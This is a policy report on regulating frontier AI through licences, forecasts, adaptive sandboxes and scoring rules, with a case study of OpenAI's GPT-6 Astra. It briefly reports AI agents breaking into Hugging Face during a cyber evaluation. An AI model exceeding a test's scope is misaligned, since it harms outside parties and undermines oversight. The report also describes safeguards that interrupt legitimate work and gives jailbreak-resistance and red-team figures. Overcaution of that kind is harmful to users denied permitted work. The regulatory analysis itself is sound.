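The warning led OpenAI to pause some work on Astra, but only the work that didn't meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company also expanded safety testing. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it hadn't yet decided that Astra was Critical.

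OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) says that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to the company's research. Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computation as the work it covered. But the Astra warning was only one cause. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to that incident. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the cost and delay the warning caused by itself.

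OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). The system card, published two days later, describes the main evidence. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In the operating system test, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

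An outside security firm, Irregular, got more mixed results. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether the August warning came true depends partly on what counts as "many" systems and how hardened they must be. OpenAI wrote the definition, issued the warning and decided that the evidence met the definition. It reached the less convenient conclusion here, but a regulator couldn't count on it doing so again.

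OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations would get the model first, with paying customers following within days. OpenAI kept the strongest cyber tools for vetted users. In its test of writing working demonstrations of attacks, the ordinary version completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks and the version for vetted defenders completed 92 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

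In the 1 September post, OpenAI gave a reassurance as well as a warning. It judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release, which let it sell the model. A regulator could reasonably have accepted that Astra was dangerous and used its own testers to check the safeguards. OpenAI had some evidence that the safeguards worked. Without its other protections, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests designed to trick it, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies found no trick serious enough to meet the test's criteria, though OpenAI found new ones in its own searches and then tried to block them. The company's leadership made the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, had already objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company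 must be that they work.

### What a regulator could have done in August

The warning came too late to affect a training licence, because Astra already existed. A regulator with power over internal use and release could still have used the 27 days to demand the unpublished test results, inspect the security around the model's weights and limit internal use to isolated computers. OpenAI had promised to let government agencies test Astra, and the regulator could have made that testing a condition of release.

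The regulator could also have agreed on the terms of the final assessment with OpenAI before anyone knew the result: which systems to attack, how well protected each had to be, how many successes would count as "many", and which outsider would decide. It could have asked for a probability at the same time, so that the warning could be scored as a forecast.

OpenAI (2026) had published a governance framework in May explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, but no American or European regulator had to approve the release. OpenAI therefore chose most of the consequences of its warning, which makes the warning weaker evidence of how the company would behave if a licence were at stake.

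### Precautionary labels

OpenAI had issued similar warnings before. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching High, the level below Critical, in biology. The following month it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, though it had no definite evidence that the product had crossed the threshold. Later that year it warned that future models could reach High in cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's models' success rate in hacking competitions had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent by November. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

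A precautionary label means that the developer applies the stricter safeguards without claiming that the model has crossed the threshold. This is sensible under uncertainty, but the label is nearly useless as a forecast because it includes no probability and no result could prove it wrong. The Astra cyber warning was resolved after 25 days, but OpenAI was still using the precautionary label for biology in September 2026, more than a year after it first did so.

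The biology label also shows how much judgement a precaution can involve. Astra exceeded OpenAI's marks on three of four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, two of which may have become too easy to be informative. It exceeded one of those marks only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct, in case the model was declining questions it could have answered. This raised its score from 63 to 90 per cent, against a mark of 80. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

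### Warnings that help the company

A warning can serve a developer's interest if it helps sell the product. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertised the model as state of the art in cybersecurity and listed its perfect ExploitBench score, which the system card described as possibly inflated. Governments are among the customers for this capability. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its work with the company. The developer is again addressing both regulators and customers, and here a high forecast may appeal to the customers.

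Regulators can still justify giving warnings more weight than reassurances despite this objection, because doing so requires only that developers don't gain from false warnings. If a developer gains 3 from publicity and loses 5 from the conditions that follow a warning, then warning about a harmless model leaves the developer 2 worse off. The regulator therefore has to make sure that a warning always brings real restrictions. But if the restrictions are too severe, developers of dangerous models will keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out.

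A second objection is that large companies may welcome strict rules because smaller rivals can't afford them. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A $50 million security programme would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A market leader might therefore gain by warning about AI in general and accepting the rules that follow.

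In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about what industry capture of American AI regulation would look like and how companies might try to achieve it. By capture, they meant bending the rules to serve private interests over public ones. Fifteen experts mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and 9 mentioned control of the information that policymakers receive. Capability forecasts could help companies set the agenda and control that information.

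The experts mainly worried that companies would obtain weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. That gives the objection only limited support, since a company seeking to burden its rivals would want strong rules. The study recorded opinions and didn't measure influence, so it can't show how often companies use warnings this way. To reduce the risk, a regulator should tighten the conditions on a model when its developer warns about that model, but look for evidence from someone who doesn't compete in the market when a developer warns about everyone's models.

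### Rules that teach developers not to look

If a worrying test result brings stricter conditions, a developer may prefer not to run the test. Suppose a developer sees a 20 per cent chance of a bad result, which would bring conditions costing it 10. Testing has an expected cost of 2, while not testing costs nothing. The regulator can reverse this incentive by applying the strict conditions to any untested model. Not testing then costs 10, so testing saves the developer an expected 8.

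This works for dangers the regulator already knows to test for. For others, the regulator depends on developers volunteering what they notice. There is a precedent in aviation, where American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty, provided no crime or accident was involved. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to punish a developer for a good-faith warning that proves wrong or comes late. The developer would still have to accept the extra safeguards.

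### Warnings about everything

Developers could also protect themselves by warning about every model. A warning would then leave the chance of danger at the original 20 per cent. OpenAI may be moving in this direction with its Critical label. It published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, eleven weeks after naming its first Critical model. The card finds that two more models are Critical in cybersecurity, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. One of them is GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its model for everyday work.

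The Critical label may be common because the models are that capable. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that on a test using recently disclosed browser flaws, the new Astra succeeded in 53.5 per cent of attempts and Sol in 50.5 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for the first Astra. The label also led OpenAI to tighten its default limits so much that the new models are less useful than the first Astra for permitted security work. But once every leading model is rated Critical, the label no longer helps a regulator choose between them. The regulator then needs to know the success rates, the kinds of target and the amount of human help, and will eventually need a higher threshold.

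### A tightening that evidence can lift

The best way to keep developers issuing warnings is probably to make the consequences quick, predictable and temporary. A warning would immediately trigger preset conditions on the model, such as isolated internal use, stronger protection for its weights and no wider release. The developer and the regulator would then agree on which tests could justify lifting the conditions and who would run them. The regulator would not ease any condition in response to a reassurance unless the developer backed it with evidence that an outsider had checked.

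The regulator would also need a deadline, perhaps 60 days, to lift the conditions or give reasons for extending them. Without one, developers would learn that a warning can leave a model restricted indefinitely. But the conditions shouldn't lapse automatically at the deadline, or a developer could wait them out without cooperating with the tests.

The evidence may justify lifting only some of the conditions. Tests of Astra confirmed the danger, so the remaining question was whether the safeguards would hold. If outside testers had found the safeguards effective, the regulator could have allowed the ordinary version, which rarely completes a working attack, and kept restricting the version for vetted defenders until it had checked how OpenAI chooses those defenders.

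## What should a licence allow when the developer always knows more than the regulator?

A licence should let a developer go as far as the regulator would on its own evidence, and leave the developer free to stop sooner. Two MIT economists, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, reach this conclusion in *Robust Technology Regulation*. Their rule addresses a problem that a loss budget does not solve. The budget limits the damage from a forecast made on one day, but a developer keeps learning after it gets its licence, usually faster than the regulator, and nobody knows in advance what it will learn.

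### A choice that goes only one way

*Robust Technology Regulation* reduces a technology to a single number, its level. For AI, this could stand for the computation used in training, the number of users, or how much work a model does unsupervised. A firm raises the level as it develops the technology and can't lower it. If the technology is safe, a higher level is better for everyone, and if it is dangerous, a higher level is worse. At the start, nobody knows whether the technology is safe, but the firm and the regulator agree on the probability that it is.

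The firm and the regulator both learn as the level rises. The firm sees everything the regulator sees and usually more, such as extra test results, or the same results a few months earlier. It is also less averse to risk than the regulator, perhaps because it bears only part of any harm, takes more than its share of the gains, or is racing a competitor. The regulator can tax or subsidize the firm according to the level it reaches, and an infinite tax amounts to a ban.

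In an invented example, a hundred firms each have one model, and 64 of the models are safe. Development has four stages. Each stage of a safe model is worth 1 to the firm and 1 to the public. A dangerous model does more harm at each successive stage, and its developer bears only a quarter of that harm. At stage 2 the harm is 4, of which the developer bears 1. The public can therefore expect to gain from stage 2 only if p, the chance that the model is safe, is greater than 4 × (1 − p), which means above 80 per cent. The firm can expect to gain if p is greater than 1 − p, which means above 50 per cent.

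| Stage | Harm to the public if the model is dangerous | Confidence in safety that the public needs | Confidence that the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 16 | 94% | 80% |
| 4 | 64 | 98% | 94% |

A regulator that knows only that 64 per cent of models are safe would stop them all after stage 1. The public would gain 64 from the safe models and lose 36 from the dangerous ones, a net gain of 28.

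### Freedom below the limit

The paper proposes letting the firm do as it likes, untaxed, up to the level at which the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself, and banning anything beyond that. The limit changes when, and only when, the regulator learns something new. The paper calls this an adaptive sandbox and proves that no other scheme of taxes, subsidies and bans has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm might learn and however much it might like risk.

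The regulator can't guarantee more than it would get by running the project itself, because the firm might know nothing extra. In the example, that limit is 28.

The sandbox always achieves at least this much. If a firm reaches the limit, the regulator gets what it would have chosen anyway. If the firm stops earlier, it must have learned something bad, and anything bad enough to stop a firm that likes risk would also have stopped the regulator. Suppose developers find an obvious flaw in ten of the dangerous models before stage 1 and drop them. The public then loses 26 instead of 36, and its net gain rises to 38.

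The firm's private knowledge therefore still affects the outcome through the firm's actions. When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August, it acted on test results that no outsider had seen. A firm that stops gives up profit, so the regulator can let it stop without checking its reasons. But a firm loses nothing by merely saying its model is safe, so the regulator gives its forecast no weight as a reason to raise the limit.

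Some other schemes offer the same guarantee, such as paying the firm to keep going until it reaches the limit. But a firm that expects a reward for the next stage may carry on after learning something that would otherwise have stopped it. The paper shows that the sandbox does at least as well as every such scheme in all circumstances, and better in some, provided the alternatives don't switch back and forth between rewarding and penalizing progress. It cites the legal scholar Hilary Allen, who complained that financial regulators had become "cheerleaders" for the products in their sandboxes. An AI licence that lapsed when a developer paused would act much like a subsidy, as would a government contract that depended on reaching the next stage.

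The regulator also has little reason to go back on its word. If a firm stops early, the regulator can infer that it would have wanted the firm to stop by then too, so it has no reason to push the firm to continue. If a firm reaches the limit and asks for more, the regulator can't rule out that the firm is only slightly more confident than before, so it has no clear reason to raise the limit. When there is a finite number of levels, the sandbox is the only scheme that both provides the full guarantee and never gives the regulator a clear reason to abandon it.

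### When honest optimism does harm

The limit protects the public even from firms that are honest and good at judging risk. Such a firm can still become confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same belief would stop, a danger the paper calls weak optimism.

Suppose the hundred firms face no limit and learn nothing during stage 1. Each is 64 per cent confident that its model is safe and needs only 50 per cent to begin stage 2, so they all go on. During stage 2, 20 of the 36 dangerous models show a serious fault inside the company, and their developers stop. That leaves 64 safe models and 16 dangerous ones, so the remaining firms are now 80 per cent confident. This is just enough for them to begin stage 3, though the public would need 94 per cent. During stage 3, another 12 dangerous models show a fault. The remaining 68 firms are 94 per cent confident and begin stage 4, for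 which the public would need 98 per cent.

Nobody has lied or miscalculated. The firms' beliefs are perfectly calibrated, since 80 per cent of the models that inspire 80 per cent confidence really are safe. A regulator that could read the firms' minds would still have wanted them to stop. The results for the public depend heavily on how the firms learn:

| What the firms learn | Public's total with no limit | Public's total with a limit at stage 1 |
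|---|---|---|
| Everything, straight after stage 1 | 220 | 28 |
| Nothing | −52 | 28 |
| A little at a time, as described above | −436 | 28 |

Without a limit, firms that learn slowly do much more harm than firms that learn nothing. Firms that learned nothing would stop after stage 2, because they would never be confident enough for stage 3. Firms that learn slowly become more confident each time nothing goes wrong, so they go on to stage 3, and the few dangerous models that remain do enormous damage.

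*Robust Technology Regulation* proves that, when the regulator isn't learning, the worst pattern of learning by firms under a broad class of taxes is one in which bad news arrives just fast enough to keep the surviving firms willing to continue. This pattern is most plausible when disasters are rare and large, because firms then have little evidence except that no disaster has happened yet.

A small difference in the firm's caution can determine whether the public's worst-case payoff has a lower bound when there is no hard limit. In one of the paper's examples, consumption grows exponentially with the level of a safe technology and shrinks at the same rate with the level of a dangerous one. The public's risk aversion is 2 on a standard scale. If the firm's is 1.6, the public's worst-case payoff without a hard limit settles at about −3, however far the technology can go, but if the firm's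 is 1.4, the payoff has no lower bound.

A tax can fail where a hard limit works. In the licensing example, a firm that is 64 per cent confident expects to gain 0.28 from stage 2, so a fee of 0.3 per stage would deter it. But a firm that had become just over 65 per cent confident would pay the fee and continue, even though the public needs it to be 80 per cent confident.

The table also shows that the public would lose 192 from holding every safe model at stage 1 if firms discovered everything straight after that stage. The paper argues that little is lost if the regulator also learns quickly, because the limit soon moves, and that the alternatives can be disastrous if the regulator learns slowly. This is persuasive when the regulator has no idea how firms learn, but a regulator with solid evidence that dangerous models can be identified at stage 1 could reasonably allow more. For one family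 of cases, the paper shows that a regulator which averages over many possible firms, instead of preparing for the worst, would still want a hard limit, though it could be higher.

### Would it help to ask for a forecast?

In the paper's main theorems, the firm reports nothing, and taxes and limits depend only on the level it has reached and on the regulator's own information. Because the theorems don't cover any scheme that uses forecasts, they don't show on their own that a regulator should ignore forecasts.

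An appendix to the 2025 version fills part of this gap. There, the regulator can ask the firm for a report at every level, base its taxes on all the reports so far, and randomize. None of this improves the guarantee, because the worst case for the sandbox is a firm that knows nothing more than the regulator and so has nothing to report. The appendix gives only a sketch of the proof, for a regulator that knows the firm's preferences. The 2024 version of *Robust Technology Regulation* had already noted that questioning firms along the way couldn't raise the guarantee. That version kept the regulator's beliefs fixed in its main model and had the firm pay a flat fee to take part.

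This result doesn't show that forecasts are useless. A scheme that uses reports might offer the same guarantee as the sandbox and do better whenever the firm does know something. The theorem that ranks the sandbox first covers only schemes without reports, so it doesn't rule this out.

The regulator could do much better if the firm learned everything it would know before it started and the regulator knew the firm's gains and losses. It could then set a fee for each stage that aligned the firm's interests with the public's. A firm that is 94 per cent confident expects to gain about 0.71 from stage 3, so with a fee of 0.71, only firms at least that confident would go ahead. The regulator could then infer what firms believed from the stage they chose, without asking them to report it.

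These fees become unreliable when the firm is still learning in ways the regulator doesn't understand. A firm might pay for stage 3 partly to find out whether stage 4 is safe, and the regulator can't tell how much that information is worth to the firm. Frontier developers are usually in this position because they discover many of a model's abilities by training and using it.

### Limiting speed as well as scale

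In the model so far, people learn only by raising the level. But some dangers, such as a side effect that builds up slowly, take time to appear even if the level stays the same. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore adds learning over time. The firm chooses a level in each period, never lower than the last. Both sides learn from raising the level, which can't be undone, and from waiting, which delays the benefits.

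The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The licence caps the technology's level in each period at that path, which limits the firm's growth from one period to the next. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee and that, when there are finitely many levels, it gives the regulator the least reason to abandon it of any scheme with that guarantee. A firm may also stay below the cap so that it can still avoid harm if bad news arrives later. The proof shows that the public is then still at least as well off on average as under the regulator's own path.

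In the licensing example, suppose public evidence exposes three-quarters of the remaining dangerous models each year, and their developers stop. The regulator opens a new stage as soon as it is confident enough:

| Year | Dangerous models still undetected, on average | Regulator's confidence | Stage it can open | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 64% | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 88% | 2 | 80% |
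| 3 | 2.25 | 97% | 3 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 99% | 4 | 98% |

The undetected dangerous models do 36 units of harm each year, because there are a quarter as many of them and each does four times as much harm. Over four years the public gains 256 units and loses 144, for a net gain of 112, four times what it would get if the limit never moved. These figures ignore losses from delay, and a regulator that considered what it might learn by waiting another year could sensibly go slower.

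A technology can also become safer over time, for instance as researchers develop defences. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their result to a technology that may change from dangerous to safe, provided the change is no more likely at higher levels. The cap can then rise even without news. They don't consider schemes in which the regulator asks for reports, and they leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

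### Rivals, hidden use and slow regulators

Real developers have competitors. *Robust Technology Regulation* considers, in an appendix, firms that share everything they learn and see immediately when a rival stops. They would all suffer in the same disaster, but each profits from its own progress. In this model they all continue until the firm with the most to gain stops, because no firm can prevent the disaster by stopping alone. The regulator can then treat the industry as if it were that firm, and the sandbox still works.

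But developers don't share everything they learn. A developer that discovers a danger might carry on because it expects its uninformed rivals to do the same. The limit would still apply to each of them, but the regulator would lose some of the benefit of developers stopping early. It could recover part of that benefit by passing a developer's warning on to every licensee, or by holding them all at their current level while it investigates. It would then have to watch for false alarms from developers that wanted to slow down a competitor.

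The regulator also has to be able to measure the activity that the licence limits. Training compute is relatively easy to measure, though a fixed limit on it allows more capable models as training methods improve. Internal use is harder to measure. A developer at its limit on customers could let the model do more of the company's own research, and a developer that seemed to have stopped expanding early might only have shifted to internal use. *Robust Technology Regulation* extends the sandbox to several measures at once, for a regulator that isn't learning. An AI licence could similarly limit compute, users and unsupervised internal work together, but the regulator would need usage logs or inspectors inside the company to enforce the limit on internal work.

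The regulator sometimes knows things the developer doesn't, since a government may have classified information about pathogens or cyberattacks. A developer might continue past the point where it would have stopped had it known this. The regulator should therefore share what it safely can and set the licence's limit to account for what it can't.

A developer could also be more cautious than the regulator, for example because it fears lawsuits, or because the government badly wants the model for defence. The theorem would then no longer apply, and the developer might stop early and deprive the public of something useful.

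The regulator's starting probability matters even more. The sandbox guards against what a firm might learn, but not against an error in the regulator's starting figure of 64 per cent. If only 40 of the hundred models were safe, the public would lose 20 in stage 1 instead of gaining 28. A regulator that took its starting figure from the developers' forecasts would be relying on those forecasts completely, even if it ignored everything the developers said afterwards. The regulator should get the figure elsewhere if it can, and use a loss budget to restrict the early stages in case the figure is wrong.

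### Gradual adoption and partial approval

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives reasons to go slowly even when nobody has private knowledge. It models an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If disaster strikes, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. Each safe year makes everyone more optimistic. For example, if there is initially a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and a coming disaster strikes at a rate of 10 per cent a year, ten safe years reduce that chance to about 8 per cent.

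The best policy is to adopt the technology first in the industries where misuse would do the least damage. Under reasonable conditions, this policy speeds up adoption only when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Firms left to themselves would switch too soon, because they bear only part of the harm. Ideally the government would tax each industry differently. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that if it can't, banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen may help. A licence could do the same by excluding the most dangerous uses at first.

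The most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. In an invented example, a new technology is twice as productive as the old one but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of a disaster that leaves an industry unable to stop using it. The old technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and society discounts the future at 5 per cent. If the new technology improves by 3 per cent a year, an industry should adopt it only if the damage after a disaster would be less than 1.75 times its output. At 4 per cent a year, the cut-off falls to about 1.4 times.

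This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so a trapped industry does more harm every year. Faster growth also widens the new technology's lead over the old one, which can justify more adoption early on, but the danger eventually outweighs that benefit. If AI is like this, a credible forecast of rapid progress is a reason for a regulator to lower a limit, though a developer might use it to argue for a higher one.

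In this model, people learn about the technology at the same rate however few industries use it, so they lose no information by limiting its use. That may be wrong for AI if some dangers appear only when many people use a system. A regulator would then have to permit some use to learn about those dangers, as it does in the sandbox.

The economist Charles Manski proposed something similar for medicines in 2009. The FDA would let a firm sell a limited quantity of a drug for a limited time while its trials continue, adjust the quantity as results arrive, and make the usual yes-or-no decision at the end. To set the quantity, the agency could minimize its largest possible regret, the rule that gave a scale of one-fifth in the earlier licensing example. If interim results in that example showed the possible loss was only 10, the same as the possible gain, the scale would rise to a half.

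Manski's rule has an advantage for AI because it doesn't require the regulator to start with a probability. But it suits drugs better in another way, because selling a drug to a tenth as many patients does about a tenth of the harm. Limiting a model to a tenth as many users doesn't reduce the harm in proportion if someone could steal it. His proposal also isn't designed to use what the firm privately knows.

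### A staged licence

Financial regulators already use limits of this kind. According to *Robust Technology Regulation*, Britain introduced its sandbox for new financial products in 2016. Firms could test a product for six months and then had to seek approval to enter the wider market, and some countries also cap the number of customers. By 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted some version. For a frontier model, a staged licence might look like this, with invented figures:

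| Stage | What the developer may do | Shortest time before the next stage | What the regulator needs before opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Train up to a set amount of compute, on isolated machines | 1 month | Results from its own testers at each checkpoint |
| Internal use | Give 200 staff access, with a cap on unsupervised work | 3 months | Usage logs and a finished study of how much the model helps novices do harm |
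| Limited release | Serve 10,000 vetted customers from its own machines | 6 months | Incident reports and a successful practice recall |
| General release | Serve any number of customers from its own machines | – | A separate licence to publish the weights |

The developer could stop at any stage without penalty or losing its place. The regulator would open the next stage only on evidence that it had gathered itself or that the developer had supplied and the regulator had verified. The licence would also have to name the required tests in advance, because the developer could otherwise choose which results to hand over, a case the two sandbox papers don't cover.

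The stages needn't be equally strict. The models assume that nobody can reverse an increase in the level. But if a developer has shown that it can recall an AI model, the regulator could open the next stage on weaker evidence than it would require for publishing the weights.

A forecast would still be useful under this licence. If a developer expected its model to be unusually good at biology, the regulator could have the right testers ready before training finished, which would shorten the wait. The regulator could also keep a stage closed in response to a warning, but it wouldn't open one just because the developer expected the model to be harmless.

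All of this depends on the regulator's ability to learn, and learning may be hard. *Robust Technology Regulation* points out that it is unclear how much the next generation of AI models will reveal about the safety of later ones. If the regulator has no testers, the limit hardly moves, and safe models stay stuck at an early stage along with dangerous ones. In the four-stage example, a regulator that learned nothing would secure a gain of 28 for the public, while one that received good evidence every year would secure 112. A legislature that creates a staged licence should therefore also pay for the testing. Otherwise, developers could fairly complain that the limit reflects the regulator's ignorance more than their models' danger.

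## Can payments and penalties make a developer's forecast honest?

Payments and penalties can make a forecast honest only if the regulator can check the forecast against a result and the developer loses more by lying than it gains. Neither condition is easy to meet for a frontier model. Britain's energy regulator tried this with forecasts that were much easier to check, and the results disappointed it.

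### Scoring a forecaster who wants the licence

A proper scoring rule pays or fines forecasters in such a way that they can't expect to do better than by reporting what they believe. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) gives the condition for a forecaster with belief b and any other report p:

E<sub>b</sub>[S(b, Y)] ≥ E<sub>b</sub>[S(p, Y)]

Y is the outcome, S is the score, and E<sub>b</sub> is the average the forecaster expects, given belief b.

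The squared error behind the Brier score meets this condition. A regulator could fine a developer k × (r − Y)<sup>2</sup>, where r is the forecast probability that a model will cross a dangerous threshold, and Y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A developer that believes the probability is 0.4, and says so, expects to pay:

0.4 × 0.36k + 0.6 × 0.16k = 0.24k

If it says 0.1 instead, it expects to pay:

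0.4 × 0.81k + 0.6 × 0.01k = 0.33k

Forecasting 0.1 when it believes 0.4 costs the developer 0.09k, which is k times the square of the gap between the two numbers. With nothing else at stake, the developer would tell the truth however small k was. But if a forecast of 0.1 wins a licence worth V and a forecast of 0.4 doesn't, lying pays unless 0.09k is at least V, which means k has to be at least about 11 times V.

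For a licence worth $1 billion, k would be about $11 billion, and even an honest developer who put the chance of danger at 0.4 would expect to pay $2.7 billion. The regulator could offset this by giving every applicant a fixed sum, without changing which report is best for the developer. But then anyone could collect the sum by applying to train a weak model and forecasting no chance of danger.

This fine still wouldn't make every developer honest. A developer that believes the probability is 0.2 loses only 0.01k, or about 0.11V, by saying 0.1. Every developer that believes the probability is between 0.1 and 0.4 would say 0.1. Raising k to 100V would narrow that range to between 0.1 and 0.2. A regulator that knew V could allow for the remaining lies by setting the official cut-off 0.1 lower than the one it wants. But only the developer knows what the licence is worth to it, and few companies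 could pay a fine of $100 billion.

### When a refusal hides the answer

These calculations assume that the regulator eventually sees the outcome. If it refuses a training licence, there is no model to test, so nobody can score the forecast. In this example, a smaller penalty is then enough to deter the lie. The honest developer pays nothing and the liar still expects to pay 0.33k, so k need only be about 3V. But a developer that expects a refusal can forecast 0.4 or 0.99 without paying a penalty, so the regulator can no longer learn from the forecast how dangerous the model would be.

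*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule doesn't produce truthful reports when forecasts are used to choose between options, because people see only the outcome of the option chosen. Suppose a forecaster with no stake in the licence believes that design A has a 30 per cent chance of crossing the threshold and design B a 95 per cent chance, and the regulator will license whichever has the lower forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the regulator licenses A and the expected fine is 0.21k. If the forecaster says 100 per cent for A and 95 per cent for B, the regulator licenses B and the expected fine falls to 0.0475k. The fine is lower because B's outcome is easier to predict, even though B is far more dangerous, and the lie about A goes undetected because nobody builds A.

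Research on decision markets, in which traders' forecasts guide a choice, offers a remedy. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that such a market is strictly proper only if the decision-maker chooses partly at random, giving every option some chance. In a strictly proper market, traders maximize their expected payment only by forecasting honestly. Payments are larger for unlikely choices to offset their low probability. If the regulator licensed the design with the worse forecast 1 time in 100, it would multiply the fine that time by 100. The forecaster would then expect to pay for errors about both designs, whichever looked safer.

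A licensing regulator could hardly do this. It would have to let one refused developer in a hundred train a model the regulator considered too dangerous, then defend that decision if the model did harm. The required k would also rise from 11V to more than 1,000V on those occasions. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know the exact rule as long as they trust that every option has a chance. But developers would probably guess that no official would allow the training. The regulator could still draw lots where mistakes would do little harm, for instance by picking a few refused designs at random and having someone train small versions on isolated machines.

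### Ofgem's menu of contracts

Ofgem, which regulates Britain's gas and electricity networks, faced a similar problem with spending forecasts. The network companies are local monopolies, and every few years Ofgem decides how much each may spend at its customers' expense. A company that spends less than it is allowed keeps part of the difference, so it has a reason to forecast high costs. Ofgem designed its Information Quality Incentive to remove that reason.

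*British Gas Trading Limited*, a decision by Britain's competition authority on an appeal against Ofgem, describes how the scheme worked. Ofgem made its own estimate of efficient spending, then set the allowance by giving its own figure a weight of 75 per cent and the company's forecast a weight of 25 per cent. In terms of this report's reliance weight, that is 0.25. A higher forecast therefore brought a larger allowance, but it also brought a smaller share of any savings and a smaller upfront payment, which could become a penalty. For a company that will actually spend 100, the same as Ofgem's estimate, the menu looked like this:

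| Company's forecast | Allowance | Share of savings or overspending | Gain or loss from spending 100 | Upfront payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | −1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 105 | 50% | 2.5 | −1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | −3.9 | −0.6 |

Suppose a company expects to spend 100 but forecasts 120, which gets it an allowance of 105. If it spends 100, it keeps half of the 5 it saved, or 2.5, and pays a penalty of 1.8, which leaves 0.7. An honest forecast of 100 would have earned it 1.7. Without the upfront payments and penalties, it would do best by forecasting 130. Ofgem set these amounts so that an honest forecast was also best at other levels of spending. For example, a company that expected to spend 120 did best by forecasting 120.

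The menu amounts to a fine proportional to the square of the forecast error. In this example, overstating costs by 10 loses the company about 0.25, overstating them by 20 loses about 1, and overstating them by 30 loses about 2.25. The 25 per cent weight on the company's forecast doesn't matter. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of workshop slides, shows that a menu with no such weight gives identical results once the upfront payments change to match.

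Ofgem concluded in its *RIIO-2 Framework* (2018) that the incentive had "not been fully effective". Over successive price controls, companies had systematically forecast more than they went on to spend, although more accurate forecasts would have earned them more. The workshop slides put the excess at between 1 and 23 per cent for different groups of companies, based partly on what the companies still expected to spend in the rest of the period. Ofgem accepted that some of the gap could be genuine savings. Nearly all the network companies attributed their high forecasts to specific factors and wanted to keep the scheme, though nobody knows what they would have forecast without it.

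One likely reason for the failure is that companies earned little extra for accuracy. Under the menu for gas distribution, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million received £12.1 million, £0.3 million less than if its forecast had been right. The menu also makes an honest forecast the most profitable one only if the forecast can't influence Ofgem's own estimate, as a footnote in the 2018 decision acknowledges. Suppose the company in the table exaggerated its forecast, giving 105 instead of 100, and this led Ofgem to raise its estimate from 100 to 101. The company's total would rise from 1.7 to about 2.2.

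Ofgem also changed the terms after the electricity distribution companies had submitted their forecasts. It found that none of the companies still under review would earn a reward, so it made the menu more generous, which reduced penalties by about £290 million at customers' expense. Ofgem said it wanted to reward companies that had provided good information. British Gas appealed, arguing that the change couldn't improve forecasts already submitted and that companies would expect the same leniency next time.

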